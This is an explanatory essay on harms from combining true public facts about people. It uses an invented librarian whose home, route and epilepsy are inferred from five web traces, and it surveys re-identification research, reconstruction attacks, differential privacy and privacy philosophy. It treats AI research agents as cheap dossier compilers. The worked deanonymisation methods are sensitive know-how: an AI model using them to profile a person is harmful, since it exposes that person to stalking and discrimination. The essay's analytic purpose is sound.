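# Harms from AI that combines true, public facts about people

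## What it means to be harmed by true, public facts

A true, public fact about a person can be harmless on its own but help to harm them when someone combines it with other such facts. Intelligence analysts call this the mosaic effect, and privacy scholars usually call it aggregation. The idea is older than artificial intelligence, but AI systems can now search the web and reason about what they find, so combining facts takes little effort.

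An invented case shows how little it takes. Carol Yates is a librarian in her forties in a mid-sized English town. Five traces of her are on the open web:

- The results of a 10-kilometre race last May list her full name, age group and running club.
- The club's page has a photograph of members drinking tea "at Carol's". Through the window behind them one can make out a pub sign and a level crossing.
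- The library's website carries the rota for its local-history desk. Carol has Tuesdays and Thursdays, until eight in the evening.
- A "Carol Y." gave a local bicycle shop five stars for delivering to her door, "as I can't drive again until June".
- Her brother thanked his sponsors for the money he had raised for the neurology ward "that looked after my sister last June".

None of these facts is remarkable alone, but together they reveal a good deal about Carol. Only one street in the town has that pub beside a level crossing, so her home is one of perhaps a dozen houses. On two evenings a week she leaves work at eight and probably cycles home. Drivers in Britain who have epileptic seizures usually have to stop driving until they have gone a year without one. A neurology ward one June and a return to driving the next June fit that rule closely. Carol has told her family that she has epilepsy,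 but the word does not appear on any of the five pages.

A stranger with this result can wait for her on a road she is likely to take, on the night she is likely to take it, or send her a convincing fake letter from an epilepsy clinic. He didn't have to break into anything to get the result, and all the facts he has are correct.

### Aggregation, error and disclosure

Aggregation harm comes from combining facts that may all be true and that would each have done little or no harm alone. It is closely related to two more familiar kinds of harm.

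Error harm comes from an output that is false, unreliable or about the wrong person. For example, a letting agent might turn Carol down for a flat because the agent's software confuses her with another Carol Yates, who has a conviction for fraud. A correction would fix that, but it wouldn't help her against the man on the road. If his notes had her street wrong, correcting them would make things worse.

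Disclosure harm comes from releasing a single secret or confidential fact. If a ward clerk tells Carol's employer about her diagnosis, the clerk has broken a confidence, and Carol can identify who did it and when. The five traces involved no such breach. The race organiser, the club, the library, her brother and Carol herself each published something that seemed ordinary to publish.

A chart of privacy harms by the Enterprivacy Consulting Group illustrates "distortion", the spreading of false or misleading information, with a creditor that reports a paid bill as unpaid. It illustrates aggregation with a credit bureau that combines someone's payment history from several creditors. Even if a bureau corrected every misreported bill, it would still combine payment histories. Many people get loans because bureaus do this. Whether aggregation does harm depends on who uses the result and for what.

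The idea that true statements can injure someone is old in law. In *The Right to Privacy* (1890), the lawyers Warren and Brandeis argued for a legal right to privacy and held that the truth of a published matter is no defence for violating it. But they also held that the right ends once a person publishes the facts herself or consents to their publication. This limit is a problem for Carol, because she wrote the review and entered a race that posts its results.

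In *Information Hazards* (2011), the philosopher Nick Bostrom gave that name to risks that spreading true information will cause harm or enable someone to cause it. He remarked that people easily overlook these risks. Aggregation harm is only one kind of information hazard, because a single dangerous fact can also be one.

The American law professor Daniel Solove gives the account closest to Carol's case. In *A Taxonomy of Privacy* (2006), he set out to map privacy problems well beyond the four interests that the torts scholar William Prosser had identified in 1960, and he included aggregation as a separate problem. "The whole becomes greater than the parts," he wrote, because combined information can reveal new facts about a person that she did not expect anyone to learn. On his site, TeachPrivacy, he emphasizes what the person expected when she provided the data, and when Carol wrote her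 review, she expected readers to learn that the shop delivers.

The "new facts" come from inference, which means deriving a fact that no source states from facts that sources do state. Aggregation puts the brother's post next to the review, and inference gets epilepsy out of the pair. Inference can also work on one source alone. Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Profiling for Pennies*, use the example of a blogger who grumbles about waiting for a "hook turn" on her commute, which suggests that she lives in Melbourne. They sort personal information by how much work it takes to get:

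- "Direct identifiable information" turns up in an ordinary keyword search, as Carol's race result would.
- "Contextually inferred information" takes some reasoning about a single source, as with the hook turn.
- "Aggregated mosaic information" comes from correlating several sources and, by definition, exists in none of them. Carol's diagnosis belongs here.

*SkillPrivus* (2026), a study of privacy harms in the add-on "skills" that people install in AI agents, adds inference to Solove's list as a separate category. It holds that deriving an attribute does not by itself violate privacy, and that whether it does depends on the stated purpose and the context. That seems right. A friend from the running club who notices that Carol has stopped driving, and guesses why, has made the same inference as the stranger but does not seem to have violated her privacy.

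In *Beyond Disclosure*, KC, Neekhra and colleagues (2026) define a stricter notion, "compositional privacy harm", by three conditions: each step is lawful in itself, each step is necessary to the outcome, and the whole chain carries information out of the setting in which someone shared it, against the norms of that setting and with a real effect on the person. They contrast this with cumulative risk, such as two systems that both have weak security, where an inspector could spot the flaw by looking at either one. In a compositional case, an inspector would correctly pass every step. The looser idea of aggregation harm suits Carol's case better, because without the photograph the stranger would not know her street but would still know the diagnosis.

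### What an agent adds

The stranger ends up with a dossier, a written profile of one person compiled from many sources. Solove (2004) notes in *The Digital Person* that European courts assemble information about a person in a dossier to reach a judgment, and argues that businesses and governments were by then assembling digital dossiers about nearly everybody. Dossiers are not new, but it still matters who, or what, could have compiled Carol's.

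A search engine given her full name would probably return the race result and perhaps the rota. It would be much less likely to return the review, which has only an initial, or her brother's post, which does not name her. Someone would still have to read the pages and see the connection.

A data broker, a company that collects and sells information about people, merges structured records. Solove describes one broker's product, Acxiom's InfoBase, as having entries for age, income, property, education, occupation, height, weight, politics and hobbies. Brokers also take personal data from public records, which before the internet often meant searching through local offices. A broker may well have Carol's address already, but its database has no column for a pub sign seen through a window or a remark about not driving until June.

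An experienced human investigator could also read the posts, study the photograph, find the pub on a map and wonder about the driving. But somebody would have to want to know about Carol enough to pay for the hours, and most people never attract that much interest.

An agent here means an AI system that pursues a task over many steps, using tools such as web search, without a person directing each step. Definitions differ more in wording than in substance. *Minding Mindful Machines* (Berrick, 2025), an issue brief for the Future of Privacy Forum, collects several. The researcher Alan Chan and colleagues describe agents as systems that pursue "complex goals with limited supervision". Two engineers at the AI company Anthropic describe them as language models that direct their own processes and use of tools. In both definitions, the user supplies a goal and the system works out the steps.

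Deep research, which OpenAI released in February 2025, was an early commercial example. According to OpenAI's *Deep Research System Card* (2025), a safety document the company published later that month, the system searches and interprets text, images and PDFs, "pivoting as needed in reaction to information it encounters". This pivoting would expose Carol. An agent that starts from her name and town finds the race result, which names her club. It then searches for the club, finds the photograph, and uses the pub sign in the photograph to search maps. If it finds a shop review by a "Carol Y." in the same town, it has to decide whether she is the same woman and so whether to keep the review. Chen and colleagues report an agent that did this kind of investigative work for under three dollars a person.

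Nobody has to ask about Carol's health. The user may have typed only "find out what you can about her". The UK's data protection regulator, the ICO, warns in *Data protection and privacy risks* that an agent may infer sensitive data and use it in a decision, even when the purpose of the task doesn't involve such data. The regulator also expects agents to create new personal information rapidly and at scale. It treats "hallucinations", the plausible falsehoods that language models produce, as a matter of accuracy, which is a separate principle in data protection law.

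### Harmless relative to what

Whether a fact is innocuous depends on what else the reader knows or can find out. Chen and colleagues give the example of a student who posts a screenshot of an email accepting a paper for an academic security conference, covers up the name, and adds that it is a first paper. Another post from the same account mentions good food near campus, and the platform displays the city from which the student posted. The city has only one university. The conference publishes its list of accepted papers with authors and affiliations, so an agent can identify the student by matching the list against the posts.

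An ordinary conference programme became harmful when combined with a screenshot that its publisher had never seen. A fact can also become harmful later. If Carol's brother wrote his post a month after her review, the review was harmless when she wrote it and became harmful when he posted, although nobody had changed it. So a publisher can't tell whether a fact is safe by checking it once, on its own.

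### Public, purchased and entrusted data

Carol's traces are public data, meaning anyone can read them without paying or asking permission. Two other kinds of data often come up in the same discussions but raise different problems.

Purchased data, or commercially available information, is data about people that anyone, including a government, can buy from data brokers. In *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War*, Amodei (2026), who heads Anthropic, objected that the US government can buy detailed records of Americans' movements, web browsing and associations without a warrant, and that powerful AI can assemble this "scattered, individually innocuous data" into a picture of anyone's life. He describes these records as coming from public sources. They are not public in the way a race result is, because Carol can look up her race result but generally has no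 way to know which companies hold a record of her movements or who has bought it.

Users also give data to assistants, and Berrick points out that agents may be most valuable when they handle sensitive material such as email, calendars and finances. *Regulating AI Agents* (2026), a legal study, describes a risk that an assistant with this kind of access will carry information from a context where it is appropriate into one where it is not. KC and colleagues give the example of a cancer survivor who tells a chatbot about the fear that the disease will return. National law entitles the survivor not to declare the old diagnosis to an insurer. The user has switched on the chatbot's memory feature, and later asks it for help with an insurance questionnaire. It drafts answers that never mention cancer but do refer to regular hospital follow-ups and a "health-related" career break. The insurer's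 software, which has no access to the chatbot, rates the applicant as a higher risk. As in Carol's case, no single step looks wrong, but here the user confided in a particular system, so there is a confidence to respect and an obvious party to hold responsible for respecting it.

One system can handle several kinds of data at once. ChatGPT agent, introduced in OpenAI's *ChatGPT Agent System Card* (2025), combined deep research's web searching with "connectors" that reach a user's own applications, such as Google Drive. Someone with an old email from Carol could add it to everything above.

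What follows is mainly about public data, because the usual protections apply to it least. Using it breaks no confidence, involves no sale that could be regulated, and often reveals no secret. But *Beyond Data Privacy* (2025), a survey of privacy risks from language models, states that public availability does not eliminate the risk, since an adversary can build a detailed profile from activities that look innocuous one at a time.

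### Three questions

Carol's case leaves three questions open. One is the factual question of what combining facts reveals, and how reliably. The example was designed so that the inference would be correct, but real data is messier. The records may describe two different Carols, the pub may have closed years ago, or the driving ban may have had some other cause.

Another question is whether combining public facts about someone wrongs them in itself. The stranger on the road plainly means Carol harm, but it is less clear that he had already wronged her when he finished reading, before he left the house. When Chen and colleagues asked 60 people whether investigating someone's public information invades that person's privacy, their answers ranged from "not an invasion" to "severe invasion", so ordinary opinion does not settle the question.

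The last concerns AI safety work, much of which looks for errors. An accuracy-centred approach counts an AI output as harmful only so far as it is false, unreliable, or wrong more often for some groups than for others. Could such an approach count what happened to Carol as a harm? OpenAI's card for deep research covers both privacy and accuracy. Under privacy, it warns that pieces of information that reveal little individually may together give "an unexpectedly comprehensive view" of someone's life. Under hallucination, it reports a test of factual questions about people, on which the model did better than its score suggested because some answers marked wrong were right. For instance, when asked about the children of a well-known person, the model might correctly name more of them than the answer key did. A parent who had kept one of those children out of the press might object to that answer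 even though it was accurate.

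## How harmless facts add up to a revealing one

Combining facts can tell the stranger who someone is, as when he works out that the "Carol Y." who reviewed a bicycle shop is Carol Yates. It can also tell him something new about a person he has already named, as when he infers epilepsy from two posts that mention June. Both can be described exactly in mathematical terms, but identification is simpler because it only requires counting.

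### Measuring a fact in bits

Suppose someone is looking for one person in a crowd. Each fact he learns about that person rules out part of the crowd. A fact that rules out half of it carries one "bit" of information, and a fact that leaves only a quarter carries two bits, because that is the same as halving the crowd twice. In general, a fact that is true of a share p of the crowd carries −log₂ p bits, which is the number of halvings needed to shrink the crowd to that share.

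The U.S. Census Bureau's *Growth in the U.S. Resident Population* gives a population of 341.8 million for July 1, 2025. Halving that number 28 times leaves one or two people, and singling out one person takes about 28.3 bits of information.

Everyday facts vary a good deal in how much they reveal, and rarer ones reveal more. Cook (2017), in *Quantifying the information content of personal data*, counts a person's sex as one bit of information. If three quarters of people can roll their tongues, learning that someone can is worth only 0.415 bits, while learning that someone can't is worth two. EFF, a digital rights organisation, measured the line of text in which a web browser reports its name and version to every site. The line carried about 10.5 bits on average, so only one in 1,500 other users would have the same one.

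Bits from different facts can be added if the facts are independent, meaning that knowing one does not change the odds of the other. Cook's *Bits of information in age, birthday, and birthdate* puts an American's ZIP code (postcode) at 13.8 bits, and ZIP code, sex and date of birth together at 29.7. That is more than the 28.3 bits needed to single out one American, so these three facts might in principle identify everyone in the country.

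The same counting works for a review signed "Carol Y." If her town has 30,000 women, one in 200 of them is called Carol, and one in 100 has a surname beginning with Y, then the town should have one or two women who could sign that way. The signature doesn't quite identify the reviewer, but another bit or two of information would.

Real facts are rarely independent, though. If you already know that someone belongs to a running club, a race result adds almost nothing. Facts can also give away more together than they do separately. In *Simple Demographics Often Identify People Uniquely*, the computer scientist Latanya Sweeney (2000) gives an illustrative table of twelve unnamed patients. Six are white and five are women, so "white" gives one bit of information and "woman" about 1.3. But only one of the twelve is a white woman, so the pair gives 3.6 bits. Anyone who knows that a certain white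 woman is in the table can therefore learn that she has hypertension. Nobody could have predicted from the separate totals that there would be only one white woman, and Sweeney concludes that one has to count the combinations themselves.

### Sex, ZIP code and date of birth

The science writer Brian Hayes (2014) gave a website his sex, ZIP code and date of birth, and learned that he was probably the only man in his area born on that date. A short calculation shows that most people would get the same result.

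The United States has about 33,000 ZIP areas, so an average one has about 10,300 residents. If people live to about 80, there are roughly 29,000 possible birth dates, and so 58,000 combinations of birth date and sex. Each neighbour of a given resident has a 57,999 in 58,000 chance of not sharing her combination. Multiplying that chance by itself 10,300 times gives 0.84, so she has about an 84% chance of being the only person in her ZIP area with her birth date and sex.

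Sweeney estimated from the 1990 census that the combination of sex, ZIP code and date of birth was likely to be unique for 87% of Americans, or 216 million out of 248 million. The share fell to 53% with town or city in place of ZIP code, and to 18% with county. *Simulating identification by zip code, sex, and birthdate* (Cook, 2018) checks whether the 87% figure is plausible, using a ZIP code of 9,330 people and 56,940 possible combinations of sex and date of birth.

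Philippe Golle (2006), in *Revisiting the Uniqueness of Simple Demographics in the US Population*, repeated Sweeney's analysis and got much lower figures, 63% for the 2000 census and 61% for 1990. He could not explain the gap because he lacked details of how Sweeney collected and analysed her data. He speculated that part of it arose because the full 1990 census data were not tabulated by ZIP code.

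Sweeney's counting rule is a likelier cause. Census tables do not give birth dates, so she compared the number of residents in each age band of each ZIP code with the number of possible pairs of birth date and sex, which is 4,380 for ages 19 to 24. If a band had no more residents than pairs, she counted every resident as likely to be unique. Otherwise, she counted none. But if 4,380 people were spread at random across 4,380 pairs, only about 37% of them would have a pair to themselves. The rule counts too few people in bands just over the limit, but by her own count most Americans lived in bands below it.

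Golle used population counts for each year of age and assumed that births are spread evenly across the year. In a group of n people with the same sex, ZIP code and year of birth, each person then has a (364/365)ⁿ⁻¹ chance of having a birthday that no one else in the group shares. Golle found that the typical American under 50 belongs to a group of about 200, which makes the chance 58%.

Another reason the 84% estimate is too high is that most people live in areas with more residents than average. If one area has 1,000 residents and another has 19,000, the average is 10,000, but 95% of the people live in the larger area. A reader of Cook's blog redid the calculation with 25,000 people per area and got about 64%, close to Golle's figure.

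Knowing the exact day of birth makes people much easier to single out. The share of people Golle found to be unique falls from 63% to 4.2% when only the month and year of birth are known, and to 0.2% when only the year is known. People who are not unique may still share their details with only a few others. Sex, county and full date of birth single out only 15% of Americans, but they place 44% in a group of five or fewer.

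### From a unique record to a name

A unique record is still anonymous until someone finds the same combination of details next to a name. Sweeney did this with hospital data, which many American states collected and passed on without patients' names but with their ZIP codes, birth dates and sexes. For twenty dollars she bought the voter list for Cambridge, Massachusetts, which had the same three details plus names and addresses. Linking an anonymous or pseudonymous record or account to a named person, as she did by matching the lists, is called deanonymisation. According to AboutMyInfo's *How unique am I?*, a page from Sweeney's own project, her earliest example was the medical information of William Weld, a former governor of Massachusetts.

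A later test shows the gap between having a unique set of details and being named. Schneier (2013) reports in *Reidentifying Anonymous Data* that about 579 volunteers in a public genetics project had given their ZIP code, birth date and sex. Sweeney's team put names to 241 of them, or 42%. Of those names, 84% were correct, or 97% if nicknames are accepted (the method's precision). The method therefore correctly named roughly 35% to 40% of all the volunteers (its recall).

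### Films and phone records

Sweeney's match needed the same three columns in both lists. Narayanan and Shmatikov (2008), in *Robust De-anonymization of Large Datasets*, showed that tastes can identify people just as well. In 2006 Netflix, then a DVD rental service, published 100 million film ratings by about 480,000 subscribers, without names, for a contest to improve its recommendations. The company assured subscribers that even if they knew all their own ratings, they probably couldn't reliably find them in the data.

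Finding one record among 480,000 takes about 19 bits of information, and a rating of an obscure film supplies far more of them than a rating of a blockbuster. The researchers' algorithm therefore compares what an attacker knows with every record, gives more weight to films that few people have rated, and accepts the best match only if it scores well above the runner-up. Even with two of eight ratings wrong and dates off by up to two weeks, it could single out 99% of records. Two ratings with dates correct to within three days were enough for 68%. For the other 32%, the attacker was only about three bits short, equivalent to a shortlist of eight records.

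These tests drew the attacker's knowledge from the Netflix records themselves. To test the method with outside information, Narayanan and Shmatikov took public ratings by a few dozen users of the Internet Movie Database (IMDb), where people often post under their real names. Two of these users matched a Netflix record, and the matches beat the runner-up by 28 and 15 standard deviations. For nearly all the others, the best candidate led by no more than two standard deviations. The researchers had no independent way to confirm the matches, and they warned that the sample was too small to estimate how many IMDb users an attacker could find.

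One of the matched users had rated films about politics and religion on Netflix that he had not rated publicly, and the researchers drew conclusions about his views from those ratings. The match is much better supported than those conclusions, since people also give films low marks for being dull.

People's movements are also distinctive. In 2013 Yves-Alexandre de Montjoye and colleagues found that four points, each a place and a time, singled out 95% of the 1.5 million people in a set of phone records. Critics replied that the dataset was small, and one estimated that the share would fall to about 1% among about 20 million people. In *The risk of re-identification remains high even in country-scale location datasets* (2021), Farzanehfar, Houssiau and de Montjoye responded with records of a million people, in which four points singled out 98%. Their statistical model put the share at 93%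 for 60 million people, though without the model they could prove only that it would be at least 22%. They also tested the critic's method on their own data, using two points, and it predicted 30%, but the true share was about 70%.

The share varies from place to place. In Shenzhen, *Re-Identification Risk versus Data Utility for Aggregated Mobility Research* found that four points singled out nearly 75% of people and that more points raised this only to about 80%. An attacker must also obtain the points. Carol's rota and race result would supply a few, although her colleagues and the other runners share some of them.

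### When each fact alone reveals nothing

In all these cases, each fact shrinks the crowd a little. Inference can work more abruptly, so that a pair of facts reveals everything when neither reveals anything. The standard example uses two fair coins, and the secret is whether they landed differently:

| First coin | Second coin | Different? |
|---|---|---|
| Heads | Heads | No |
| Heads | Tails | Yes |
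| Tails | Heads | Yes |
| Tails | Tails | No |

Someone who sees only that the first coin is heads is left with the top two rows, one "no" and one "yes", so the odds are still even. Seeing only the second coin also leaves the odds even, but someone who sees both coins knows the answer. Computer scientists call this rule XOR, short for "exclusive or".

Information theory has a notation for this. The entropy H(S) is the uncertainty about a secret S, in bits, and for a yes-or-no question with even odds it is 1. The mutual information I(S;X) is how much of that uncertainty disappears, on average, when someone learns X. If X₁ and X₂ are the coins, then:

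I(S;X₁) = I(S;X₂) = 0, but I(S;X₁,X₂) = H(S) = 1 bit.

A fact is "individually innocuous" with respect to a secret if its mutual information with that secret is zero or close to it. This definition also makes precise the earlier point that harmlessness depends on what the reader already knows, because someone who has seen the first coin learns the whole bit from the second.

Dates can behave like the coins. If someone picks two months at random, either month alone gives no information about the gap between them, but the two together determine it. Part of the evidence about Carol was a gap of this kind. Her review mentions one June and her brother's post mentions another. Neither page mentions the one-year gap between them, which fits the rule on seizures and driving.

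Her case differs from the coins in two other ways. Her brother's post is not completely harmless by itself, because a stay on a neurology ward already makes epilepsy more likely. And the two posts together don't make the diagnosis certain, because a British driver may also have to stop driving for months after an unexplained blackout.

Still, the coins show why checking facts one at a time can fail completely, and checking them in pairs can fail too. If someone tosses thirty coins and the secret is whether the number of heads is odd, seeing any twenty-nine of them reveals nothing about the secret, but seeing all thirty reveals it. A cautious publisher would have to check every combination of facts. Carol's five traces have 26 combinations of two or more, but thirty traces have more than a billion.

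### Rebuilding a database from its statistics

Publishing only totals can still reveal facts about individuals. Suppose the library surveys its staff's health and reports that four of them have epilepsy, and that three of those four work outside the local-history desk. If Carol is the only person on that desk, subtracting three from four shows that she has epilepsy.

The library could add random errors to its totals. In 2003 the computer scientists Irit Dinur and Kobbi Nissim proved that this fails if the answers remain accurate enough and an outsider can ask enough questions. *The Theory of Reconstruction Attacks* (Cohen, Nikolov and colleagues, 2020) explains how the proof works.

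Suppose 1,000 people each have a yes-or-no secret. An outsider uses other facts he knows about them, such as age and job, to define groups. For every possible group, he asks how many members have a "yes", and each answer may be wrong by up to 50. He then looks for a list of 1,000 guesses that fits every answer to within 50. Any such list must be right about at least 800 people.

If a list is wrong about more than 200 people, at least 101 of those mistakes must be of the same kind, say "no" where the truth is "yes". The outsider asked every question, so one of them was about exactly those 101 people, though he doesn't need to know which. The true total for that group is 101, so the answer he got was at least 51. The list puts the total at zero, which is more than 50 away from that answer, so he would already have thrown the list out.

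Asking about every group is impossible in practice, since 1,000 people form more groups than anyone could list. Dinur and Nissim also found an efficient attack that needs only about as many random questions as there are people, or a modest multiple of that. But it requires more accurate answers, with errors well below the square root of the number of people, which is about 32 for 1,000 people and 1,000 for a million. Cohen and colleagues quote a summary by Cynthia Dwork and Aaron Roth: "Giving overly accurate answers to too many questions will inevitably destroy privacy."

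Reconstruction attacks have also worked in practice. Some of the same researchers used them against Diffix, a commercial system designed to prevent reconstruction. In 2018 the Census Bureau tried a larger attack on its own data, and the result led it to adopt a stronger protection for the 2020 census. But preventing reconstruction is not enough to protect privacy. If the holder of a database deleted a random half of the records and published statistics on the rest, an attacker could not rebuild three quarters of the database, but the statistics could still expose everyone in the remaining half.

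### Privacy budgets and the open web

The Census Bureau adopted differential privacy, a definition that grew out of these attacks. An organization meets this definition by adding enough random noise that including or leaving out one person changes the probability of any published result by at most a factor of e^ε, where e is about 2.718 and ε (epsilon) measures the privacy loss. When ε is 0.1, the factor is about 1.1, so the results would look much the same whether or not Carol was in the database.

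In differential privacy, the privacy losses from separate releases add up, a property called composition. Ten releases with an ε of 0.1 each have a combined ε of at most 1, which means that including one person's data can change the probability of any set of results by a factor of at most about 2.7. Whoever holds the data can therefore set a limit on the total loss in advance, often called a privacy budget, and stop answering queries when it is used up.

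Privacy losses can add up quickly. *On the difficulty of achieving Differential Privacy in practice* examines a set of travel statistics whose publishers guaranteed an ε of 0.66 for any single trip. A conservative total for one person's trips over a week is 46.2. The factor is then about 1 followed by twenty zeros, so the guarantee rules out almost nothing. That is a worst case, but in a simulated attack, knowing the 32 distinct trips that one of the researchers took in a typical week would let an attacker be 95.4% certain that he was in the data.

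A budget of this kind needs someone to hold all the data, add the noise and count the releases, and nobody does this for Carol. The five people and organisations behind her traces each publish without knowing what the others have published or will publish, and none of them can stop the others when the total gets too high. They can't sensibly add noise either, because a rota with random errors is useless to anyone who wants to visit the desk. A fact published exactly has no finite ε. Differential privacy also limits only what people can learn from Carol's own data, so it wouldn't stop the stranger from using the general rule on seizures and driving.

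The blunter remedy is to publish less. In *Large-scale online deanonymization with LLMs*, Lermen, Swanson and colleagues (2026) use language models to match people from ordinary prose. They note that the only defence that generally worked for datasets like Netflix's was not to release them, but that this is hard to apply to online posts because the posts are what make online communities valuable.

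## Whether combining public facts can wrong a person

Suppose the stranger works out where Carol lives and what illness she has, then closes his laptop and never goes near her. Carol never hears of it. He has not harmed her, but he may still have wronged her, as someone who secretly reads a friend's diary wrongs the friend even if nothing comes of it. The argument that he has wronged her has three premises and a conclusion:

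1. People have a claim over some conclusions about themselves: others owe it to them not to seek out or spread those conclusions without permission.
2. A person who publishes the facts behind a conclusion does not thereby give up her claim over the conclusion.
3. Someone who combines the facts reaches the conclusion without her permission.
4. So combining facts can wrong a person, even if none of the facts was secret.

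Philosophers have attacked all three premises.

### A claim over conclusions

Carol told her family that she has epilepsy, but told the readers of a shop review only that she couldn't drive. The philosopher Andrei Marmor holds that the right to privacy protects choices like this, because people have an interest in a reasonable measure of control over how they present themselves and in showing different sides of themselves to different people. Rumbold and Wilson adopt his account in *Privacy Rights and Public Information* (2018). Nissenbaum draws on a similar idea in *Protecting Privacy in an Information Age* (1998), citing James Rachels, who argued that people decide how close a relationship is partly by deciding what the other person gets to know.

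The claim covers only some conclusions. Nobody can fully control what others think of them, and Marmor thinks nobody should have too much control over it. Rumbold and Wilson also exclude judgements of character. Other people get to decide whether Carol is wise or generous, but her epilepsy is part of her history, which she can tell or keep to herself.

Judith Jarvis Thomson gave the classic statement of the sceptical view in 1975, when she denied that anyone has a right that others not know a given fact. She wrote that a man's privacy can suffer from how someone looks at him or listens to him, but not from someone "simply knowing something about him". Mainz (2022) quotes this and builds on it in *Inferences and the Right to Privacy*. Marmor also thinks that privacy mostly concerns how people get information. The first premise is compatible with Thomson's point if it covers what people do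 to reach a conclusion or do with it afterwards, but not simply knowing it.

Another objection is that combining public facts discloses nothing new. In 1990 the software company Lotus and the credit bureau Equifax announced a set of discs with the names, addresses, incomes and buying habits of about 120 million Americans. Some of this information was inferred. The companies cancelled the product after an estimated 30,000 letters of protest, but Nissenbaum recounts that their executives never accepted that it would have violated anyone's privacy. They argued that all the information came from the public domain.

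*Contextual Integrity Up and Down the Data Food Chain* (Nissenbaum, 2019) retells a story by the legal scholar Ruth Gavison that suggests what is wrong with this defence. A priest mentions that the first person who confessed to him had committed a murder. At a party, a man greets the priest and mentions that he was the first person to confess to him. Neither has told anyone that the man is a murderer, but a guest who heard both remarks now knows it.

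Solove's taxonomy, as the Open Rights Group sets it out, separates collecting, processing and disseminating information, and places aggregation under processing. On his account, then, combining facts that have already been collected can create a privacy problem before anyone discloses anything.

These replies show that there is something new Carol could have a claim over, but not that she has a claim. Someone could use her race time and a railway timetable to work out which train she probably took home last May. That would also be new, but it hardly seems to wrong her. Solove's taxonomy is also a list of problems, and a problem can exist without anyone violating a right. In a debate with María Angel and Ryan Calo, Solove (2026) defends this approach as more inclusive and flexible than an "essentialist" one. His account is good evidence that aggregation affects people, but Carol's claim has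 to come from an interest like the one Marmor describes.

### What a person gives up by publishing

Thomson imagines that you own a picture and have a right that others not look at it. She argues that you waive this right, whether or not you mean to, if you invite someone to look, let people look if they like, or absent-mindedly leave the picture where a visitor would have trouble not seeing it. Thomson does not discuss inference, but Rumbold and Wilson point out that her reasoning seems to apply to it. If the picture shows you at school, and you have waived your right over it, you have also waived your right over whatever a viewer can work out about your schooldays.

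The charity Samaritans, which runs a suicide-prevention helpline in Britain and Ireland, reasoned similarly in 2014. It launched Radar, a web app that scanned the public tweets of everyone a user followed and alerted the user to signs of distress. The people who wrote the tweets did not know about the app and had not agreed to it. Samaritans said that the tweets were public, so "user privacy is not an issue". Many people disagreed, and the charity took the app down permanently nine days after launch.

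Rumbold and Wilson reply to Thomson that nobody can waive a right by accident. If you give a neighbour your key so he can water the garden, he has no right to swim in your pool, even though the key lets him in. If the couple next door are shouting at each other with the windows open, you can't help knowing that they are arguing, but you should try not to follow the details.

Rumbold and Wilson then extend this to inference. Suppose an actress called Annabel has a rare genetic disorder that she keeps private. To encourage others to donate their DNA to research, she posts her genetic code online under her name, without realising that it reveals the disorder. A researcher called Brian notices the disorder and tells the newspapers. Annabel waived her right to privacy over the code by publishing it intentionally, but Rumbold and Wilson conclude that Brian still violates her privacy because she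 did not mean to reveal the disorder.

In reply, opponents can argue in two ways that whoever publishes information accepts what follows. The first, which Mainz takes from Lauritz Munch, is that consent is a kind of communication, and what people communicate can differ from what they intend. If Carol does something that counts as agreeing, she has agreed, even if she was thinking of something else. The second, which Mainz adds, is that many people now know that companies draw inferences from what they share online.

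The other reply is that people can lose a right without waiving it. *Privacy Rights Forfeiture* argues that negligent or reckless conduct can forfeit privacy rights. An American court took a similar view in *United States v. Scott*, a case Nissenbaum discusses. Tax agents had pieced together documents that the defendant had shredded into strips 5/32 of an inch wide and thrown away. The court held that the defendant had accepted an obvious risk, even though people who shred their papers clearly don't mean to publish them. Rumbold and Wilson would resist this, noting that someone who carelessly leaves the keys in her car still owns the car.

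Carelessness is a poor description of what Carol did. A person is negligent if she ignores a risk that a careful person would have noticed. The risk in Annabel's case was at least noticeable, since a genetic code is an obvious place to look for a genetic disorder. To notice the risk in Carol's case, a careful person would have had to foresee that a remark about driving would one day be combined with a remark about a ward. Carol also did not write the remark about the ward, and neither her brother nor anyone else who posted about her could waive her rights for her.

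Mainz discusses a case in which Facebook uses what a woman's friends have posted to infer her politics, although she has no account. He doesn't think this violates her rights, because everyone draws conclusions about third parties all the time. He may be right, but his argument defends making the inference and does not show that she gave anything up.

The objection could get stronger with time. If everyone comes to know what an agent can do with a review and a thank-you note, posting a review will look more like accepting the result. Nissenbaum anticipated this in 1998, writing that if privacy norms were only current conventions, critics could reply that people would soon get used to new ones. She therefore argued that at least some norms must protect something valuable in itself, such as people's freedom to form relationships on their own terms.

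### Carol's facts in their settings

Nissenbaum argues that people who let themselves be seen do not necessarily agree to everything that follows from it. Supermarket shoppers accept that other shoppers will see what is in their trolleys, but not that a company will record the contents, sell the record and use it to model their behaviour. Patent law also separates showing something from giving up control of it, since an inventor publishes how a machine works but keeps the right to decide who may build it.

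*Privacy as Contextual Integrity* (Nissenbaum, 2004) sets out a general theory of privacy. It argues that every social setting has norms about personal information, and that surveillance in public violates privacy by breaking them. *Privacy as Contextual Integrity (Part 2)* (Zimmer, 2005) explains that some of these norms govern which information is appropriate to a setting. For example, a patient tells a doctor about her body but not her salary. Other norms, called norms of distribution, govern where information may go next.

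Her later work describes each flow of information by five parameters: whom it is about, who sends it, who receives it, what type of information it is, and on what terms it passes between them. She calls these terms the "transmission principle", and examples include "in confidence", "with consent" and "required by law". Two of Carol's traces and the stranger's dossier compare as follows:

| Parameter | Library's rota | Brother's post | Stranger's dossier |
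|---|---|---|---|
| Subject | Carol, as a librarian | Carol, as his sister | Carol, as a target |
| Sender | The library | Her brother | The stranger's agent |
| Recipient | People planning a visit | His sponsors | The stranger |
| Type of information | Opening hours of a desk | Thanks for a ward's care | Address, route home, diagnosis |
| Transmission principle | Posted to help visitors | Shared in return for donations | Compiled without her knowledge |

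The information now reaches someone it wasn't meant for, on terms that nobody in the original settings would have recognised. Asking only whether the facts were public misses this difference between the columns.

Nissenbaum presumes that a mismatch like this is a violation, then asks whether the new flow of information might be better than the old norm. She would first consider the interests of everyone affected, then ethical and political values such as fairness and freedom, and then the purpose of the setting. Medical confidentiality, for example, spares patients embarrassment and also protects their health and other people's, because patients who fear exposure lie to their doctors or stay away. Similarly, a charity run depends on people being willing to explain why they are running. If a thank-you note can expose someone's sister, fewer people will write one. The stranger's dossier seems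 to fail all three tests, since it serves only his curiosity.

Carol's diagnosis is the hardest part of her case for this theory to handle, because the stranger inferred it and nobody sent it to him. Nissenbaum compares inferred data to the higher links in a food chain, which depend on the links below, and asks whether the norms for the raw facts are enough to govern what someone derives from them. They don't seem to be enough in Carol's case, since a norm about thank-you notes has little to do with epilepsy. It seems more sensible to treat the diagnosis as medical information, however the stranger got it, and to ask whether he should receive it.

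### Thinking and finding out

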